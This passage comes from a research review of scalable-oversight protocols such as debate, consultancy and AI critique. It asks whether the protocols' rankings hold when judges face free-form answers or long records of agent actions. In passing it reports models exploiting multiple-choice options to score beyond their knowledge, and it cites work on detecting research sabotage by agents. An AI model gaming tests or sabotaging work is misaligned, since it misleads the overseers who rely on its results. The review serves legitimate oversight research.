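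In a second study, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they recorded a first judgement, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions did not help, and both groups ended with 73% or 74% accuracy. People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. The effect persisted in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

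Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The questions may also have been misleading, so that an online search would favour the wrong option whether or not the person had seen the model's answer. Ten people who worked without AI help averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to about 90%. Testing many more such people on just the questions that the model got wrong would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

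If the bias is real, it affects some protocols more than others. In debate with assigned answers, the judge does not know which side the system would choose. In open consultancy or proposer-critic debate, the judge sees the system's answer first and may read everything afterwards as support for it. Recchia and colleagues warn that this could happen even without consultancy if evaluators can guess what the system would claim. Rankings from assigned debates may therefore be too favourable to debate as a developer would use it.

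### What purpose-written claims gain and lose

Writing new claims solves some of these problems. No model can have memorised the answer key, and the experimenter can choose a subject on which people are about equally likely to be right or wrong. An experiment can then measure both how many wrong answers a protocol corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

The drawback is that the set is small and reflects its authors' choices. Carro and colleagues' 100 pairs cover only ten topics, and judges who are wrong about one claim may be wrong about others on the same topic. For single model judges, the correlation within topics was at most 0.04, so the 100 pairs provide as much information as at least 74 independent ones. This eases the concern about sample size, but ten topics are still a narrow basis for conclusions about factual questions in general.

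The researchers checked the true claims against reliable sources but did not have experts verify the pairs. Some answer keys are open to argument. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but an expert might ask what counts as an organ.

A more serious weakness is that in all ten topics the true general statement is that people have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one is that they have not or cannot. A judge with no knowledge of the topics would do very well by always choosing the claim that implied success. Each person saw only one topic and so could not learn the pattern, but a debate might still make people more willing to believe in technology. That would raise their accuracy on this set and lower it on a set about technologies that do not exist. Mixing the two kinds of topic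 would show whether debate helps people find the truth or only makes them more optimistic.

The same pattern complicates the experiment in which people read about one claim and then judged another on the same topic. They judged the second claim correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the first claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result was not significantly above chance, and learning that supersonic aircraft exist would be enough to answer many of the other questions about them.

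Claims about facts too recent for any model's training data would rule out recall, but the debaters would then know no more than the judge. The experimenters would have to give the debaters a text, which would recreate the information gap in QuALITY. Invented logic puzzles avoid both recall and the information gap, but they exclude the factual beliefs that human judges bring to real questions.

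## Whether rankings carry over to open-ended and agentic work

In nearly all experiments so far, the judge receives either two answers, exactly one of which is right, or a single answer that a program can grade. People seldom ask AI systems such questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of real user queries in which only 7.2% resembled multiple-choice questions. Kenton and colleagues (2026) write that protocols like debate are most needed for summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's actions, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values, but their own training experiment covered only mathematics.

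### One question in four formats

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, discuss a school science question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, meaning one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel.

Suppose an experimenter cuts the four options to two, the car engine and the refrigerator. A judge who knows only that refrigerators make things cold can then get the answer by elimination, whereas ruling out the refrigerator from the original four would still leave three. With only two options, any point against one also supports the other.

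Without answer options, the question becomes how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. A burning candle or a chemical hand warmer would do. An answer can also be partly right. Someone might propose the candle but explain that melting wax gives off heat, when melting absorbs heat and burning releases it. The judge then has to decide whether to accept a good demonstration with a wrong explanation.

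Finally, a teacher might ask an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, to prepare the whole lesson. The agent chooses a reaction, works out quantities for twelve groups, orders the materials and writes the instructions. A wrong unit in the order could ruin the lesson, while a clumsy sentence in the instructions would hardly matter, so the judge has to find the steps that matter in a long record of the agent's actions.

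| Format | What the judge decides | What a guess scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Which one is right | 50% |
| Four options | Which one is right | 25% |
| Free answer | Whether it is acceptable | 50% for a coin flip, or 80% for always accepting if the system is right 80% of the time |
| Task with 20 steps | Whether the result is acceptable and, if not, where it went wrong | 67% for always accepting, and 5% for picking the one bad step at random |

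The last row assumes that each step has an independent 98% chance of being right and that any wrong step spoils the result. With 50 steps, only 36% of the records are flawless, so a judge would do better by rejecting everything, which scores 64%. The best blind strategy changes with the length of the task, even though the agent is equally reliable at each step.

### What the judge loses without a pair

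Comparing two answers is easier than assessing one. Suppose the judge scores each answer with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one point, and right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones. If the judge sees a right and a wrong answer together and picks the one with the higher score, it is correct 76% of the time. If it sees answers one at a time, half of them right, and uses the best cut-off, it is correct 69% of the time.

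A misplaced cut-off adds further error. A lenient judge, whose cut-off is one point too low, accepts 93% of right answers but also 69% of wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to 62%. When the same judge compares two answers, its leniency raises both scores equally and doesn't affect which one it picks.

This could affect the ranking of protocols. In a debate over two supplied answers, the judge can weigh one case against the other and doesn't need a standard for how good an answer must be. In consultancy, the judge hears only one case, so leniency towards the speaker causes mistakes. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore depend on having two answers to compare. A critic of a free-form answer gives the judge objections, but the judge still has to decide how serious an objection must be to reject the answer.

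When the judge is given two answers to choose between, each also starts with an even chance of being right. When the system writes its own answer, the verdict depends partly on how often the judge expects the system to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found an example of this while collecting clinicians' opinions for *FindTheFlaws*, a group of datasets for testing oversight. The clinicians evaluated GPT-4's long answers to 319 medical exam questions, most of which it had got wrong. After the first 149, the researchers told them that the model was right on only 20% of such questions.

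The one clinician who evaluated every answer then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians, who split the questions among themselves, showed no significant change. The later questions were not a random sample, so they may also have been easier. Still, the result suggests that information about the system's record can change a judge's verdicts as much as a protocol does.

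Without a supplied pair of answers, the two debaters may not have opposite sides either. If two systems write their own answers and each is independently right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of questions, both are wrong on 9%, and exactly one is right on only 42%. In an earlier online post, Elasky and Nakasako therefore let the judge decide that both sides had won or that both had lost. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the study with human debaters described a related problem in training. When both answers are wrong, it is unclear how to choose between them in a way that improves the model.

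### How options change the scores of models that answer

Several studies from 2025 measure how much answer options help a model that answers questions by itself. They show what information the options contain, but they do not test judges.

Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 test sets, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, with and without options. If a model answers a share *F* of the free-text questions correctly and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its expected score with options is

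*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*.

A model that is right on 60% of free-text questions should therefore score 70% with four options and 80% with two. Raman and colleagues call any excess over this expected score "exploitation". If the same model scored 78% with four options, its exploitation would be eight points.

Large models tended to do significantly better on multiple-choice questions than in free text when they could reason after seeing the options. When they had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. Replacing one option with a statement that no other option was correct reduced the advantage, but making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it. A model judge in a debate also reasons after seeing both answers, so it has the same opportunity to exploit them.

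A model can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to choose from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options. It scored 83% on a newer edition of TruthfulQA, which has only two options per question and replaced an edition in which picking the odd one out had worked well.

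The TruthfulQA result matters most for oversight because a debate judge usually sees two options. A judge who notices the same patterns could choose the true answer whatever the debaters argued. This would raise the judge's unaided accuracy, leave less room for protocols to improve on it, and make the protocols look more alike. But Chandak and colleagues trained their model to find such patterns, and they point out that a model that also sees the question may not use them.

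Balepur and colleagues question whether a test is always flawed if models can answer it without seeing the questions. They gave 12 models only the answer options from three test sets, and every model did well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-2. The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on shallow cues. One model picked "car engine" because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

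More often, the models used knowledge that the test was meant to measure, either ruling out false statements or trying to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question on ARC and answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer. If they are right about how the models answered, a high score from the options alone means that the options contain much of what the judge needs, but the question may still be useful for testing oversight.

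Removing the answer options can also restore headroom. Chandak and colleagues gave models GPQA Diamond questions without the options and had another model check whether each reply matched the correct answer. Scores fell by more than 20%, with the best model reaching about 60%, and some models changed places in the ranking. The models were from 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

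However, the questions changed along with the format. Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options, so the researchers kept only those that had one clear answer. These were 126 questions from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share from science and mathematics.

Two formats can give the same average score but different results on individual questions. On hard problems from MATH, the model scored about 50% when it judged each option separately as true or false, and 52% when it answered freely. But the two formats agreed poorly on which problems the model had solved. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the true-or-false format scored 0.43 against the free-answer grades, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. An experimenter who uses multiple-choice results to decide which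 questions a system "knows" could therefore misclassify many of them.

### Judges who have no answer key

Chandak and colleagues also tested models as graders of free-form answers, which is closer to the judge's job in an oversight experiment. A model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the true grades on MATH (0.97 on the same scale) when it was given the right answer to compare with. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the right answer and only 0.72 without it.

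When two leading models graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions without the answer key, over 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. A comparison between two answers would hide this leniency, so a judge that looks reliable in a two-option experiment may accept too many wrong answers when it grades free-form ones.

Human experts can make the same mistake. In *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician who judged GPT-4's medical answers accepted 92% of the correct ones but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 found hard, where its mistakes may be unusually convincing. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because the clinicians typically spent about half an hour on each question and could search the internet.

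### Detecting a fault and identifying it

In a two-option experiment, a judge who rejects a bad answer for a bad reason still counts as correct, but a judge reviewing an agent's work often has to say what needs fixing. *FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions whose faults experts have described, so researchers can check both the judge's verdict and the reason for it. One of its five datasets contains the medical answers. Two contain worked solutions with errors, one based on GPQA Diamond and the other covering mathematics, physics and finance. The fourth contains computer programs and arguments about whether they work. The fifth contains 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' comments on each sentence.

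Several models were about equally good at telling correct from flawed solutions but differed more at naming the flaw. On the GPQA-based set, GPT-4o roughly matched o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at judging whether a solution was correct but was much worse at identifying the error. People showed a similar pattern in the programming set. In 92% of cases, experts correctly judged whether an argument accurately described a program's correctness. When the argument was wrong, they named the same problem as the reference expert in only 60% of cases.

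When an argument reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, the experts' explanations matched the reference only 26% of the time. The correct verdict gave them no reason to look for a mistake.

These scores probably understate how often people and models found a real fault. A long argument can contain several faults, and a reader who named a different one from the reference could be marked wrong. The scores also depend on a Claude model's judgment of whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

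The distinction affects how a protocol should be scored. Two protocols could produce the same number of correct verdicts even if one led the judge to the actual fault more often, and the two would tie in existing rankings by accuracy. Recchia and colleagues tested models and experts on their own, without debate or any other protocol, so their results do not show which protocol would be better at locating faults.

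### Critiques of summaries and code

Written criticism has helped people check material that has no answer options. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise code, using programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs.

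Elasky and colleagues mention that critics in both lines of work also invent problems. They add that larger models in the 2022 research were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Stronger critics may therefore not keep pace with the systems they examine.

A critic's false objections do more damage in long records. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps. In a flawless record of 50 steps, it will raise at least one false objection 64% of the time. If the judge rejects every record that draws an objection, most flawless records of that length will be rejected. A judge can avoid this by checking each objection, but longer records will then take more work.

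These experiments compare working with a critique to working without one. They do not compare critique with consultancy or with a debate in which the author can reply, so they cannot confirm a ranking of the three.

### Research papers and agents' records

Havranek and Irsova tested multi-agent debate on finished research in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026). For each of 44 economic meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, the researchers who wrote it ranked three AI reports on the paper by how useful they were for improving it. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass, and two tools in which several agents debated produced the others. All three reports had the same length and layout.

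On average, the paper authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above one debate tool and 0.57 places above the other, even though the second tool used about thirty times as many tokens. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to win.

The result is only indirect evidence about debate as an oversight protocol. The agents discussed a paper to write a report and did not argue opposite sides before a judge. Authors may also consider a report useful even though it misses a serious error, or dislike one that finds it.

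On open-ended work, replacing a human judge with a model can reverse a ranking even when the material and the reports stay the same. Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put one of the debate tools first. AI judges also almost always placed the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually placed it first. There was no answer key, so the experimenters could not check who was right.

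There is less evidence about agents and large research codebases. In a preliminary research note from November 2026, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues report that debate was little or no better than a single judge at reviewing research codebases.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues made a broader comparison of oversight methods using four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a war game. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, and every method worked less well as the system got stronger. The games differ in their tasks as well as their rules, so the ranking does not show how debate would compare with another protocol for overseeing the same agent's work.

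The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers three approaches: debate, training a hierarchy of models to help with evaluation, and process reward modelling, which scores each step of a solution. Results in mathematics favour process reward modelling when each step has an answer that can be verified. Open-ended agent work often lacks such answers, and the review concludes that it is premature to rank the approaches for agents in real use.

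### Why a ranking might carry over

A critic that points to a checkable fault should help the judge in any task format. If a program crashes on a particular input, the judge can confirm this whether the program is one of two options or the only answer. The same applies to a summary that contradicts its source, or an order for 12 litres of a liquid when a lesson needs 1.2.

The gains that Elasky and colleagues found on code and logic support this argument, because their proposers wrote their own answers and the judge had no second option. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than with consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. Chandak and colleagues' judges erred most often by accepting wrong answers, so free-form answers may give a critic more to correct than supplied pairs do. However, Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to fuzzier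 work, such as creative writing or experiment design, as a hypothesis.

A fault that the judge can check may also have no bearing on whether the verdict is correct. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, expert reviewers found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the correct verdict. A critic could truthfully attack many such arguments, and the judge might have to redo much of the work to find out whether the conclusion still holds, as with a flawed step in mathematics.

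### Why it might not

Some true answers are hard to defend with reasons. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model may have good statistical grounds for its first choice but be unable to put them into words, while a less likely word is easier to argue for. A debater trained to win would do better by defending the less likely word. They expect this problem wherever recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning.

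Recchia and colleagues do not test this argument. The hidden-text experiments offer it some support: human judges sometimes went wrong because the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Critics may face the same difficulty with open-ended work when an experienced reader can tell that a research plan is poor but cannot point to any single mistake.

Faults can also be small and scattered across a long piece of work, so the critic has to show the judge how they add up. Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to 150 words, which may be enough to point out one bad step in a mathematical solution but leaves little room to explain how ten minor problems together undermine a report. With a higher limit, the critic might overwhelm the judge again.

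Other faults are a matter of degree. The experts on law, surgery and Lojban reviewed 4,843 sentences for *FindTheFlaws* and disagreed about whether 890 of them (18%) had a serious problem. Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out when they scored the models, which is reasonable because the sentences have no agreed answer. But an open-ended task contains many such sentences, and a protocol's results on the other 82% don't show how it handles the disputed ones.

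Having the judge compare two essays or two research plans would avoid the need for a cut-off and might preserve some of debate's advantage. But the judge would then decide only which piece is better, and both could still be unacceptable.

### The missing comparison

No known study has run the same oversight protocols on the same questions with both supplied options and free answers, or compared the same protocols on short questions and on agents' records. In the nine-set study, the judge was always given two answers, even in open debate, while the proposer-critic study used generated answers. Debate did better in the proposer-critic study, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the answer format.

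Researchers could adapt the design that Raman and colleagues used for models that answer alone, which keeps each question fixed and changes only its presentation. Chandak and colleagues published free-answer subsets of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro that contain 619 questions. If two protocols gave different verdicts on a fifth of these, the 95% interval for the gap between the protocols would be about ±3.5 points in each format. The interval for the change in that gap from one format to the other would be about ±5 points if the errors were independent. An experiment of this size could detect a large reversal but would probably miss a small one.

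To compare protocols on agents' work, researchers would first need records of that work in which experts had marked the serious faults. The disagreements in *FindTheFlaws* suggest that producing these would be slow and expensive. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether to score a protocol on reaching a correct verdict, finding the faulty step or leading to a usable correction, because each choice could put a different protocol first.
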